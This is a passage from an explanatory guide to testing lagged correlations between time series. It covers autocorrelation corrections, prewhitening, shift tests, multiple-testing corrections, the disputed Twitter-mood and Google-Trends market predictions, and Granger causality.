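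In one study, researchers correlated the resting activity of one region of a person's brain with that of 114 regions of another person's brain. Activity in the two brains should be unrelated, so about 6 regions should have been significant at the 5% level by chance. The uncorrected test found 40, and the researchers' corrected test found 3. As Bartlett's formula predicts, the correction barely changed the score of one of the 114 regions that had almost no autocorrelation, even though the region in the other person's brain was strongly autocorrelated.

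Bartlett's formula assumes that the two series are unrelated. This is the right assumption for testing whether a peak could be due to chance, but it gives the wrong margin of error for a real correlation. Afyouni and colleagues add terms for the correlations between the series, at lag zero and at other lags, so their method can also give a margin of error for a strong correlation.

Correcting the sample size takes little computing, leaves the data as they are and works at any lag, since shifting a series doesn't change its autocorrelations. But it relies on estimates of those autocorrelations. If the analyst in the first worked case estimates both autocorrelations at 0.85 when the true value is 0.9, the effective sample size comes out at 81, the threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.22, and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 11%. The problem is worse with short records, which tend to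 give estimates that are too low. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* also raises the concern that these estimates are uncertain.

### Prewhitening

Prewhitening removes the autocorrelation from one series before computing any correlation, so that the ordinary band applies:

1. Fit a model that predicts x from its own past, such as x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + shock.
2. Replace x with what the model fails to predict, here x_t − 0.9 x_{t−1}. If the model is right, this is white noise.
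3. Apply the same filter, with the same coefficients, to y, giving y_t − 0.9 y_{t−1}.
4. Correlate the two filtered series at the chosen lag and compare the result with ±1.96/√n.

Applying the same filter to both series preserves the delay between them. If y is exactly x from five steps earlier, then filtered y is filtered x from five steps earlier, and the correlation at lag 5 is still 1. The filtered y need not be white noise, because the band is valid as long as one of the series is white.

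Prewhitening also sharpens the peak. In the same example, the correlation before filtering is 0.9 at lags 4 and 6 and 0.66 at lag 1, so the chart shows a broad hill like the one in Stata's gas furnace data. After filtering, the correlation is close to zero at every lag except 5. Prewhitening is therefore much better for estimating the length of a delay than correcting the sample size, which widens the band but leaves the hill unchanged.

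Prewhitening depends on finding the right model, and Cliff and colleagues found that it often failed. They took scans of unrelated people, smoothed them with a filter standard in brain research, and tested for a link at the 5% level. The usual test gave false positives in 41.8% of cases. The rate was over 88% after prewhitening and 4.7% with their version of the sample-size correction. In their simulated data, prewhitening with a well-chosen model helped with one kind of smoothing and almost nothing else.

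These smoothed series are hard to turn into white noise, because the smoothing removes some frequencies almost entirely, and a model that predicts a series from its recent past can't easily restore them. Twelve-month changes in an economic series are hard too, since no model of this kind with a limited number of past values turns them exactly into white noise. It is simpler to go back to the monthly changes they were calculated from, which are much easier to model.

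Filtering can also weaken a real relation. Yuan (2023) notes in *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations* that prewhitening can remove dependence between the series along with the autocorrelation within them. Afyouni and colleagues make a related point about brain scans, where the interesting signals are slow and prewhitening shrinks slow movements while magnifying fast ones. The same objection could apply if money affects prices gradually over a year or more. The best course is then to keep the smooth series, correct the sample size, and accept that ten years of data count as only about 15 independent observations.

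### Why shuffling fails

Both methods so far rely on a formula for how much chance correlations vary. Another approach is to measure this directly by generating many artificial copies of y, called surrogates, that have no connection to x, and correlating each one with x. If the real y correlates more strongly with x than any of 19 surrogates does, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the series were independent) is 1/20, or 0.05.

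The easiest way to make a surrogate is to shuffle the values of y into random order. This works when the values are independent, because every order is then equally likely. Shuffling a time series destroys its autocorrelation, so each surrogate is close to white noise. By Bartlett's formula, the surrogates' correlations with x then have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 in the first worked case. Correlations between independent series of that kind have a standard deviation of 0.14. Shuffling therefore gives roughly the ordinary band, with all of its false positives, and more shuffles don't help.

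Yuan simulated pairs of independent island populations, some following random walks and others fluctuating around a stable size. At the 5% level, tests based on shuffling wrongly detected a link in 30% to 92% of the pairs, depending on the type. The method is still common in published research, and Yuan suggests this may be because some popular software uses it by default.

Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, prove that shuffling can give the wrong false-positive rate however much data there is. They also prove that it becomes valid in large samples if the analyst divides the estimate by a standard error that allows for dependence over time, and does the same for every shuffled copy. The test's validity then depends mostly on the standard error, and estimating it raises the same problem of where to cut off the lags.

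Other kinds of surrogate keep the autocorrelation. One method splits y into sine waves, shifts each by a random amount and adds them up again. This assumes that y has a normal distribution. Another method rearranges whole blocks of y, and *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* uses it in a test that is valid for large samples. However, the autocorrelation is broken where the blocks join, and the analyst has to choose a block length.

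### The truncated time-shift test

Sliding y along in time leaves its order intact, so all of its autocorrelation survives. If x and y are related at one particular lag, the correlation there should be higher than at other offsets. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, turn this idea into a test with a guaranteed false-positive rate:

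1. Line up the series at the lag to be tested, so that the pairs of interest share the same row.
2. Choose a number r and delete r values from each end of x.
3. Take a stretch of y as long as the shortened x, and slide it from r steps earlier to r steps later. This gives 2r + 1 correlations, one of which is the unshifted one. If a negative link would count too, use absolute values.
4. Let B be the number of these correlations that are at least as large as the unshifted one, including itself.
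5. Compute u = B/(r + 1), and reject independence at the 5% level if u is 0.05 or less.

With 120 months and r = 19, the shortened x covers months 20 to 101. The stretch of y moves from months 1–82 to months 39–120, which gives 39 correlations. If the unshifted correlation is the largest, B is 1 and u is 1/20, or 0.05. If any other correlation is at least as large, u is at least 0.10 and the result is not significant at the 0.05 level. With a smaller r, u is always above 0.05, because B is at least 1. Raising r to between 20 and 38 doesn't help either, because u is still above 0.05 when B is 2.

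We divide by r + 1, even though there are 2r + 1 correlations, because neighboring shifts use nearly the same data and so are not independent comparisons. The proof for r = 19 defines a shift as a local peak if its correlation is higher than at every other shift within 19 steps on either side. Any two shifts in a run of 20 are at most 19 steps apart, so at most one of them can be a local peak. If y is stationary and independent of x, all shifts are equally likely to be local peaks, so the unshifted position has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being one.

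Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, independently found the same test and proof, and showed that the bound cannot be tightened. If the correlation spikes once every 20 shifts, for example, exactly one shift in 20 is a local winner. Dividing by 2r + 1 would then give a p-value of 0.026 when the true probability is 0.05. This more lenient formula becomes valid as the number of shifts grows. Harris says it has twice the power of the strict one but doubts that this is worth the risk of false conclusions.

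The proof requires only that the shifted series is stationary. The other series can have a trend or any distribution. An analyst testing a money supply that grows every year against asset returns should therefore shift the returns.

Yuan and Shou compared the test with its rivals on ten kinds of simulated series, eight of them stationary, with 15,000 independent pairs of each. In the stationary cases, the shift test never gave false positives more than 5% of the time. Every rival exceeded 5% in at least one case, including the sine-wave and block methods, two formulas that allow for autocorrelation, and a shift test that divides by 2r + 1. That result sounds worse for the rivals than it is, because the study designed four of the eight cases to be difficult for existing tests. It does show that none of the others has the same guarantee. (The shift test also did well on random walks and on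 series with a trend, but the proof doesn't cover those.)

### What the guarantee costs

When the relation is linear, the test misses more real relations than competing tests. It also needs the right lag. Yuan and Shou simulated linear series of 400 steps in which one affected the other after two steps. When they tested at the correct lag, they detected the link more than 80% of the time, whatever the value of r. At lags of zero or four, they rarely found it. The lag has to come from theory or from separate data. Lining up the series at the highest peak on the chart makes B equal to 1 in advance, so the test will give a positive result whether or not a link exists.

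This problem is severe for smooth series. Suppose the true lead between two series of 12-month changes is six months and the analyst tests five. The correlations at leads of six and seven months will probably be at least as high as the one at five, so B is about 3, and a p-value of 0.05 requires an r of 59. Deleting 59 values from each end of a 120-month record leaves two. With data like these, the test can detect the relationship only if the analyst tests the exact lead.

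If one series has a much longer record, researchers can shift it without shortening the other. Yuan and Shou tested whether the ends of 36 ice ages over the last two million years were related to slow cycles in the Earth's orbit. Astronomers can calculate the orbit for millions of years into the past and future, so they kept the whole climate record and shifted the orbital series by up to ten million years either way. They found a link with the tilt of the Earth's axis, but not with the other two orbital cycles. They did not use an earlier estimate that ice cover lags the tilt by about 9,000 years, because it came from the same planet's history and using it would have amounted to choosing the lag from the data.

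### Wrapping the series around

A common alternative is to move the values that slide off one end of the series to the other end. This keeps every observation, which is useful in a short record, but it puts the last value next to the first, and the two may be very different.

Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, show that, under three conditions, wrapping keeps the false-positive rate close to the one the analyst chose. Both series must be stationary, which is a stronger condition than the truncated test requires. The dependence within each series must fade over time, and the measure of association must not change much when a few consecutive values do.

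The paper tested the method on the daily opening prices of two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, from 1999 to 2021. In each of 10,000 trials, it drew a 100-day window for each company at independently chosen dates, so the windows should have been unrelated. The false-positive rate was far too high for prices, but about right for daily returns and for squared returns, a measure of volatility. The paper attributes the failure to the strong dependence of prices on their own past. Yule's explanation of nonsense correlations suggests why this dependence matters. A 100-day stretch of prices usually slopes up or down, and wrapping cuts the slope into two pieces that no longer match the slope of the other series, so the unshifted correlation looks exceptional beside the shifted ones. When both windows covered the same dates, the method detected the link in all three kinds of data, so using returns instead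 of prices still left a strong signal.

Liang and colleagues also test whether two series show a shared event at one particular moment. Near the middle of a record, stationarity alone limits the false-positive rate to about four times the intended rate. At the end of the record, there is no such limit unless dependence fades over time. In the chipmaker data, prices again produced far too many false positives on the last day, the one that interests a trader most.

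Shift tests of either kind do poorly with very regular series. *Robust circular cluster-based statistics for respiration-brain coupling* argues that a shifted copy of a rhythm like breathing can be so similar to the original that the test underestimates a real effect. This reduces the test's power somewhat but does not produce false positives. The paper favors a refined version of the sine-wave method, which Yuan and Shou warn can be unsafe when the data don't come from a normal distribution. Yuan and Shou also show that if two series repeat in perfect step with a period shorter than 20 steps, their own test can never detect the link at the 5% level, because a shift of one full cycle gives the same correlation. Monthly economic data with a strong seasonal pattern come close to this case. With r = 19, the comparison includes shifts of twelve months in both directions, so an analyst should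 remove the seasonal pattern before running the test.

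## Counting the searches

Tests for a single lag assume that the analyst chose it in advance. People who report a lead have normally looked at many lags, and often at several signals and date ranges. The highest of forty correlations is usually large even when all forty are due to chance, so the more correlations an analyst has searched, the higher the largest one must be to count as evidence.

### The best of forty lags

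Suppose an analyst tests the correlation between two unrelated white-noise series at 40 lags, using the 5% level. Each correlation has a 95% chance of staying inside the usual band of ±1.96/√n. If the 40 correlations are independent, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one lag looks significant.

To bring the overall rate back to 5%, the analyst has to allow each lag only about a 0.05/40, or 0.00125, chance of falling outside the band. A normal variable falls more than 3.2 standard deviations from its mean with about that probability, so the band becomes ±3.2/√n.

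| Independent lags searched | Chance that at least one passes the usual test | Band that restores 5% | Band with 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | ±1.96/√n | ±0.18 |
| 10 | 40% | ±2.8/√n | ±0.26 |
| 40 | 87% | ±3.2/√n | ±0.29 |
| 100 | 99% | ±3.5/√n | ±0.32 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | ±4.1/√n | ±0.37 |

The band widens slowly as the search grows, so a strong correlation can fall outside it even after a very large search, but a modest one may not. With 120 paired observations of unrelated white noise, the largest of 40 correlations exceeds 0.22 in magnitude about half the time. CryptoSlate's best correlation between daily changes was 0.16. If the writer tried every lead up to the 42-day limit, noise would usually have produced a stronger correlation.

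Chance correlations also tend to be stronger at the longest lags, because those lags have the fewest pairs. In CryptoSlate's data, the standard deviation of a chance correlation was about 0.08 at lag zero and 0.09 at 42 days, the lead the search selected. A lag selected from the very end of the range, as this one was, is more suspect.

Correlations at neighboring lags are rarely independent. If x is white noise and y has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the chance correlations at neighboring lags are themselves correlated at about 0.9. Searching 40 such lags is equivalent to searching fewer than 40 independent ones, so 87% is an upper limit and the ±3.2/√n band is stricter than necessary.

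### Testing the largest correlation

The analyst can avoid guessing how many independent lags there are by using the largest correlation over all lags as the test statistic:

1. Fix the range of lags before looking at the data, for example 0 to 40.
2. Compute the correlation at every lag in the range and record the largest in absolute value.
3. Make 199 surrogate copies of y that keep its autocorrelation but have no connection to x.
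4. Search each surrogate over the same lags, and record its largest correlation too.
5. Count the surrogates whose largest correlation is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 200. This is the p-value.

If nine surrogates match or exceed the real series, the p-value is 10/200, or 0.05. The surrogates go through the same search as the real data, so any dependence between lags affects both equally. A common mistake is to search the real data over 40 lags and then check the surrogates only at the winning lag, which brings back the 87% problem. If the number of pairs varies a lot between lags, the analyst should multiply each correlation by the square root of its number of pairs before comparing them.

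Shifted copies of a series can serve as surrogates, but each shift has to be longer than the range of lags, or the search will find the original peak again. A short record has few such shifts. With 120 months, wrapping the series around and searching lags 0 to 40 leaves only the 39 shifts from 41 to 79, and neighboring shifts give similar results.

### Signals, transformations and dates

Someone who tries every combination of 40 lags, five measures of money, three smoothing lengths and four start dates has made 2,400 comparisons, even if the final chart shows only one. If these comparisons were independent, the band would be about ±4.3/√n, or ±0.39 with 120 pairs.

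The choice of date range is easy to overlook when counting searches, because each range seems reasonable by itself. Suppose an analyst has ten years of data on two unrelated series, computes the correlation over the latest year, the latest two years and so on up to ten, and reports the most significant result. The chance that at least one of the ten correlations is significant at the 5% level is about 19%. That is less than the 40% for ten independent tests, because the ranges overlap, but nearly four times the nominal 5%.

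The Bonferroni correction, which gave the ±3.2/√n band above, handles any list of tests:

1. Count all the tests, including the ones that failed. Call the number m.
2. Divide 0.05 by m.
3. Treat a result as significant only if its p-value is below that.

The Bonferroni correction works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But it counts forty nearly identical tests as forty, which makes it stricter than necessary. Holm's version is slightly more lenient. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so if the smallest p-value exceeds it, no result is significant under either method.

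### White's Reality Check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes a newsletter scam. The swindler tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he does the same with only the people who got the correct forecast. If he starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received ten correct forecasts after ten weeks, and some may pay for the eleventh. An analyst who tries thousands of forecasting models and keeps the best one can fool himself in the same way, because some models will have good records by chance.

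White's remedy is to compare the winner with the best result that luck would produce from the same set of models:

1. Choose a benchmark, such as buying and holding the index.
2. For every model tried, compute its average advantage over the benchmark. Record the largest.
3. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of dates at random from the real one. Use the same dates for every model.
4. For each model, subtract its real average advantage from its average advantage in the artificial history. Record the largest difference.
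5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference is at least as big as the winner's advantage in step 2.

The subtraction in step 4 removes any real skill and leaves noise. Drawing blocks preserves the autocorrelation, and using the same dates for every model preserves the similarities between them. A hundred almost identical trading rules therefore count as little more than one, whereas a Bonferroni correction would treat them as a hundred separate tests.

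The method needs the results of every model in the search. White points out that allowing for other people's searches would require their results too, which an analyst seldom has. The method can also be too strict, because step 4 treats a model far worse than the benchmark as if it were equally good, and a long list of such models makes it harder for a good one to pass. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) applies the method to trading rules based on past prices.

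### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Traders usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy with no merit has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over five years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of many worthless strategies can therefore look good. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this, and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution:

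1. Count the independent strategies tried, N, and find the standard deviation s of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Estimate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would have on average:
SR₀ = s · [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]
Here Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718.
3. Subtract SR₀ from the winner's Sharpe ratio, divide by the standard error of that ratio, and convert the result to a probability with the normal distribution. The standard error is larger when returns include rare, severe losses.

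With 45 strategies, the bracket in step 2 is about 2.24, so with s = 0.45 the expected best Sharpe ratio, SR₀, is 1.0. Suppose the best strategy's Sharpe ratio is 1.5. That is 0.5, or 1.12 standard errors, above SR₀, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.87, below the 0.95 that analysts usually want. If the analyst had tried only that strategy, SR₀ would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999.

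These numbers match a rule of thumb cited by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, that a researcher with five years of daily stock data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. Like the Reality Check, the correction depends on a full count of the variations tried, and people seldom write down the ones they abandoned.

### Twitter mood and the Dow

*Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010; published in the *Journal of Computational Science* in 2011) reports the best-known disputed lead from social media. It uses 9.85 million tweets that about 2.7 million users posted between February 28 and December 19, 2008. Bollen, Mao and Zeng kept tweets with phrases such as "I feel" or "I'm" and turned them into seven daily mood series. One, from a program called OpinionFinder, measured positive against negative words. The other six, Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and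 Happy, came from a psychological questionnaire whose 72 terms they had expanded to 964.

For each mood, they fitted seven pairs of models of the daily change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. The first model in each pair used the Dow's changes over the previous n days, with n from 1 to 7, and the second added the mood's values over the same days. Each pair gave a p-value, which is low when adding the mood improved the fit by more than chance normally would. Seven moods and seven values of n gave 49 p-values, all from data covering February 28 to November 3.

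Four of the 49 p-values were below 0.05, all for Calm: 0.013, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.036, at lags of two to five days. We would expect two or three by chance alone. The Bonferroni threshold for 49 tests is 0.001, and the lowest p-value is thirteen times that. Even if we treat the seven models for each mood as a single test, leaving seven tests, the corrected p-value is 0.013 × 7, or 0.09.

Next they trained a neural network to predict the Dow from its last three values, alone or with some of the moods, and tested it on the 15 trading days from December 1 to 19. With Calm added, it got the direction right on 13 of 15 days, or 86.7%. (The abstract says 87.6%.) This was the best score among eight sets of inputs, and the worst was 46.7%. The network got 11 days right, or 73.3%, using only past values of the Dow, so adding Calm gained two correct days. A method that is right 73.3% of the time would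 get at least 13 of 15 days right about one time in five.

Bollen and colleagues put the chance of getting exactly 13 of 15 guesses right by luck at 0.32%, and raised it to 3.4% to allow for about 11 possible test periods of that length in their data. But they didn't allow for the eight sets of inputs. If those were independent, the chance that at least one would get 13 or more right in some period would be about 28%. All eight include the Dow's past values, so they aren't independent, and the true figure is below 28% but above 3.4%.

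### What the replication found

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, bought the tweets that matched the original search phrases from Twitter. Users had deleted about 10% of the matching tweets since 2008. The original algorithm was proprietary, so they could not copy the Calm series exactly. They built their own measures of calmness and, for their main tests, chose the one that looked most like the published chart. They also extended the data back to July 19, 2007, restoring months that the original study had left out without explanation.

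| Days of mood used | Calm, Bollen and colleagues | Replication, same dates | Replication, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

On the original dates, Lachanski and Pav's replication found one p-value below 0.05, which was 0.029, and several close to 0.05. With the earlier months restored, none was below 0.05, for this measure or for the other three they tried. The 0.029 is not strong evidence, because each p-value in the replication is the lowest from several ways of handling moods on weekends and holidays. Lachanski and Pav chose the lowest on purpose to favor the original result.

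They then tested forecasts on the 40 trading days from November 4 to December 31, 2008. With models fitted to the longer record, adding mood raised a linear model's accuracy from 60% to 62.5% and lowered a nonlinear model's from 67.5% to 57.5%. None of the changes was statistically significant.

Lachanski and Pav see this as consistent with data snooping, and suspect that the original authors chose the start date because it gave low p-values. The evidence doesn't prove that, since Twitter had few users in 2007 and outages left days with no data, which could be an innocent reason to start later. Mood might also matter more in a crisis, which Lachanski and Pav mention but could not test. But a relation that appears in eight months of data and disappears when the record is doubled is a poor basis for forecasting.

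They also found a possible error unrelated to multiple testing. The original study rescaled the mood series using the average of the days before and after each date, so a value of Calm could include information from later days. It is unclear whether the p-values were calculated from the rescaled series.

Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants to trade on Twitter mood. It closed less than a year after opening, and its assets sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Pav had calculated that being right 86.7% of the time would give a Sharpe ratio above 8, far more than any published strategy for timing the market. The closure is weaker evidence than the replication, because funds fail for many reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with a Sharpe ratio of 8.

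Lachanski and Pav say they contacted the original authors repeatedly from 2012 and got no "meaningful response". mathbabe's *Academic publishing versus retraction* (2015) describes a reply of sorts to an earlier critic, who had written to the journal arguing that the results were consistent with data mining. The critic seems to have been Pav, because the 2017 paper's references credit Pav with the blog posts that set out the critique. One reviewer found the original claims "severely exaggerated", and a second was skeptical but wanted the authors to have a chance to respond. The editor then sent the critic a long, hostile review with an original author's name on it, and rejected the letter.

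According to people who commented on the post, the review criticized the use of multiple-testing corrections and pointed to the consistent run of low p-values for Calm. One commenter defended this argument by saying that random p-values would almost never line up in a single column. Overlapping tests would produce such a run, though, and these tests overlap because the three-day model contains everything in the two-day model. Lachanski and Pav doubt that overlap explains the exact pattern, because the Dow's daily changes were not independent in 2008, but the run of low values is still closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

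### Google searches and arcade games

Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*, simulated trading the Dow based on how often people searched Google for a term. If searches in one week were above their recent average, the strategy sold the index for the following week, and otherwise it bought. They tried 98 terms on data from 2004 to 2011 and reported a gain of 326% for a strategy based on a financial term. On average, the strategies also beat random buying and selling.

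The best term, "debt", had a t-statistic of 2.3, which would be significant if "debt" were the only term tested. But if none of the terms has predictive value, the expected maximum of 98 independent t-statistics is about 2.5, by the formula used in the deflated Sharpe ratio. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, point out that the second-best term was "color", at 2.2, which the original paper and the press did not discuss.

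They then ran the strategy on words with no connection to finance: 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They used a longer average of past searches and traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow.

| Keyword list | Best keyword | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | bone cancer | 2.4 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 | 2.4 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol | 2.7 |
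| Terms from Preis and colleagues | investment, Nasdaq | 2.0 |

Many people can think of a reason why interest in "debt" would predict share prices, but nobody would invent one for interest in a 1980s arcade game. Comparing the two kinds of keyword is a simple version of the tests above, since the results for the unrelated words show how good the best keyword looks when there is nothing to find.

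A second problem is that the list of financial terms came partly from issues of the *Financial Times* published up to 2011. The test for 2004 therefore used words that became important later, such as "debt", which an investor in 2004 would not have known to look up.

The follow-up *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed, 2014) averaged the strategy over all the financial terms and a hundred averaging lengths, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best-performing ones. After small trading costs, the Sharpe ratio was 0.12, and the strategy made no gains from 2011 onward. The gains stopped two years before Preis's paper came out, so publicity can't explain it, though Preis had warned in Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves* that the signal could stop working once many people knew about it.

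Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed don't conclude that search data are useless. The t-statistics of the financial terms tended to be positive, which a small real effect could explain, and their first paper reports gains with other keywords and assets. In the follow-up, a more elaborate system earned 0.183% a week from Google data and 0.169% from past returns alone. The difference was not significant, so the search data seemed to add little to the information already in prices.

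### Thousands of signals, one price

Kolonin, Raheman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Generic Time Series Data Applied for Market Prediction*, used lagged Pearson (ordinary) correlation to look for signals that move before Bitcoin's price. They treated a correlation with later price changes as a sign of causation. The 1,791 candidates were 21 measures of the language and volume of posts on each of 80 Twitter and Reddit channels, plus 111 measures from the Binance exchange. They shifted each candidate by −10 to +10 days.

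That makes 1,791 × 21, or 37,611, correlations at the daily frequency alone, and they also examined the exchange data by the hour, minute and second. If all the candidates were noise, about 1,900 of the daily correlations would pass the usual 5% test. The social media data covered 184 days, for which the usual band is ±0.14 and the Bonferroni band is about ±0.36.

The paper combined many measures instead of reporting the best single one. For each lag, it weighted every measure by its correlation with the price change and added measures, most promising first, as long as the combined correlation rose. The social media indicator reached a correlation of 0.8 with the next day's price change.

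This procedure would give a high correlation even if every measure were pure noise. Each unrelated measure has a small accidental correlation with the price, and weighting by that correlation makes every contribution positive, so they add up. For M independent noise series over n days, the combined correlation is about √(M/(M + n)). With 184 days, 327 noise series are enough to reach 0.8, and 1,680, the number of social media measures, would give 0.95. The real measures overlap heavily, so noise with the same overlap might give a lower correlation, but a correlation of 0.8 on the same days used to set the weights is not evidence of a lead.

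Overfitting alone does not so easily explain why the indicator worked much better one day ahead than at any other lag, because a purely overfitted indicator should do about equally well at all of them. This could be a real effect, but a one-day error in matching dates would also produce it if people were posting about price moves that had already happened. Testing the fixed weights on later months would help settle the matter.

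Kolonin and colleagues tried to forecast prices, but the neural network they describe used data from the exchange, not the social media indicator. Most of their models failed to beat the forecast that the next price will equal the last one. A combination of five networks beat it for a couple of days in June 2021, but not over whole months.

A related paper, *Social Media Sentiment Analysis for Cryptocurrency Market Prediction* (2022), compared 308 sentiment series from 77 channels with Bitcoin's daily price changes at 15 lags, which makes 4,620 correlations. It found correlations of about 0.15 at leads of one or two days, and suggested that the large volume of data might make these meaningful. More posts can make each day's measure of sentiment more accurate, but the sample is still 184 days of price changes. With a sample that size, a correlation of 0.15 would barely pass the usual significance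 test even if it were the only one computed.

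## Whether the leading series adds information

A peak can remain significant after correction for autocorrelation and for searching, yet be useless for forecasting when y's own past already contains all the information x has about y's future.

### A real lead that is no use

Suppose each value of y is 0.9 times the previous one plus an independent shock, scaled so that y has a variance of 1. Let x be a noisy measurement of y, equal at each step to half of y_t plus enough independent noise to give x a variance of 1 too. The same-time correlation is then 0.5. Because y changes slowly, x is also correlated with later values of y. The correlation between x and the value of y k steps later is 0.5 × 0.9^k, which is 0.45 at one step and about 0.30 at five. With 500 steps, Bartlett's formula puts the 5% significance threshold at about 0.16. Both correlations are well above it, as they should be,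 because the relation is real.

But x doesn't help predict tomorrow's y if today's y is already known. Tomorrow's y is 0.9 times today's plus a shock that hasn't happened yet, and x is only today's y plus noise. The correlation between x and tomorrow's y is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and all of it comes through today's y.

The chart is symmetric about zero, with a correlation of 0.45 at both lag −1 and lag 1, and it peaks at zero. This pattern suggests that the apparent lead may only reflect persistence, but someone who plots only the positive lags will miss it. Symmetry is not proof, because two series that help to forecast each other equally well can also produce a symmetric chart. Nvidia's trading volume and Yahoo searches for its ticker come fairly close to this pattern, so much of the searches' apparent lead could be persistence in trading volume.

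### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, built this comparison into a definition of cause, starting from a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous step, and let U − x be the same information without the past of x. Write σ²(y | U) for the variance of the error in the best forecast of y from U. Then x causes y if

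σ²(y | U) < σ²(y | U − x)

x is defined to cause y if forecasts of y get worse when the past of x is left out and all other information is kept. This definition assumes that the future cannot cause the past.

Nobody has all the information in the universe, U, and Granger called this requirement the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition. He replaced U with a specified set of series, D, and allowed only linear forecasts. With two series, the question becomes whether the past of x and y together forecasts y better than the past of y alone. His full name for the result was "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". The method can therefore miss nonlinear relations, it concerns the expected value of y and not its volatility, and the answer can change with D, for instance if D leaves out a common driver.

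Granger also defined feedback, in which each series causes the other, and instantaneous causality, in which the *current* value of x improves the estimate of the current y. He suspected that instantaneous causality often appeared only because the data were recorded too infrequently. If x affects y one day later but the data are recorded only every two days, part of the effect will seem simultaneous.

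### The test

1. Regress y on a constant and its own last p values. Add up the squared errors and call the total S₀.
2. Add the last q values of x to the regression, using the same dates. Call the new total S₁.
3. Compute F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] / [S₁/(n − k)], where n is the number of dates and k is the number of coefficients in the larger regression, here 1 + p + q.
4. Compare F with the F distribution with q and n − k degrees of freedom.

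S₁ is never larger than S₀, because extra predictors can always fit some of the noise. Each useless lag of x reduces the sum of squared errors by roughly one error variance on average. F divides the actual reduction per lag by the estimated error variance, so it is about 1 when x adds nothing.

In a made-up example with 120 months and three lags of each series, the larger regression has 7 coefficients, which leaves 113 degrees of freedom.

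| Series being forecast | Squared errors, own past only | Squared errors, both pasts | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 240 | 216 | (24/3)/(216/113) = 4.19 | 0.008 |
| x | 90 | 88 | (2/3)/(88/113) = 0.86 | 0.47 |

The second row shows the same test in the opposite direction, which an analyst should always run. Here x helps to forecast y, and there is no sign that y helps to forecast x. Significant results in both rows would have indicated feedback.

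Two series may be related even if the test is significant in neither direction. The NASDAQ and NYSE composites are plainly related, although their daily returns are almost uncorrelated at a lag of one day and neither would be much help in forecasting the other. Belongia and Dickey's *Prefiltering and Causality Tests* therefore goes too far in saying that an analyst who finds nothing in either direction can conclude that the two variables are unrelated.

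In the noisy-copy example, y's own past forecasts y with an error variance of 0.19, and adding the past of x does not reduce it. One lag of x forecasts the next x with an error variance of 0.95, and adding one lag of y reduces this to 0.80. With 500 steps, F would be about 95, so the test would correctly show that y helps to forecast its noisy copy, even though the chart is symmetric.

The result depends on y being free of noise. Granger discusses a hidden series A that affects x one step later, and two noisy indicators of A. Either indicator alone helps to forecast x. By Granger's definition, each still causes x when both are in the information set, since averaging two noisy readings gives a better forecast than using one, although Granger wrote that neither does. If A and all the noises are white with variance 1, the forecast error variance for x is 1.5 with one indicator and 1.33 with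 both. Two noisy measures of the same thing can therefore both pass the test without either affecting x.

With three or more series, a negative result applies only to forecasts one step ahead. Estima's *(Granger) Causality*, a page from the manual for the statistics package RATS, points out that if z helps forecast x and x helps forecast y, z can help forecast y two steps ahead even if it doesn't help one step ahead.

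### How many lags

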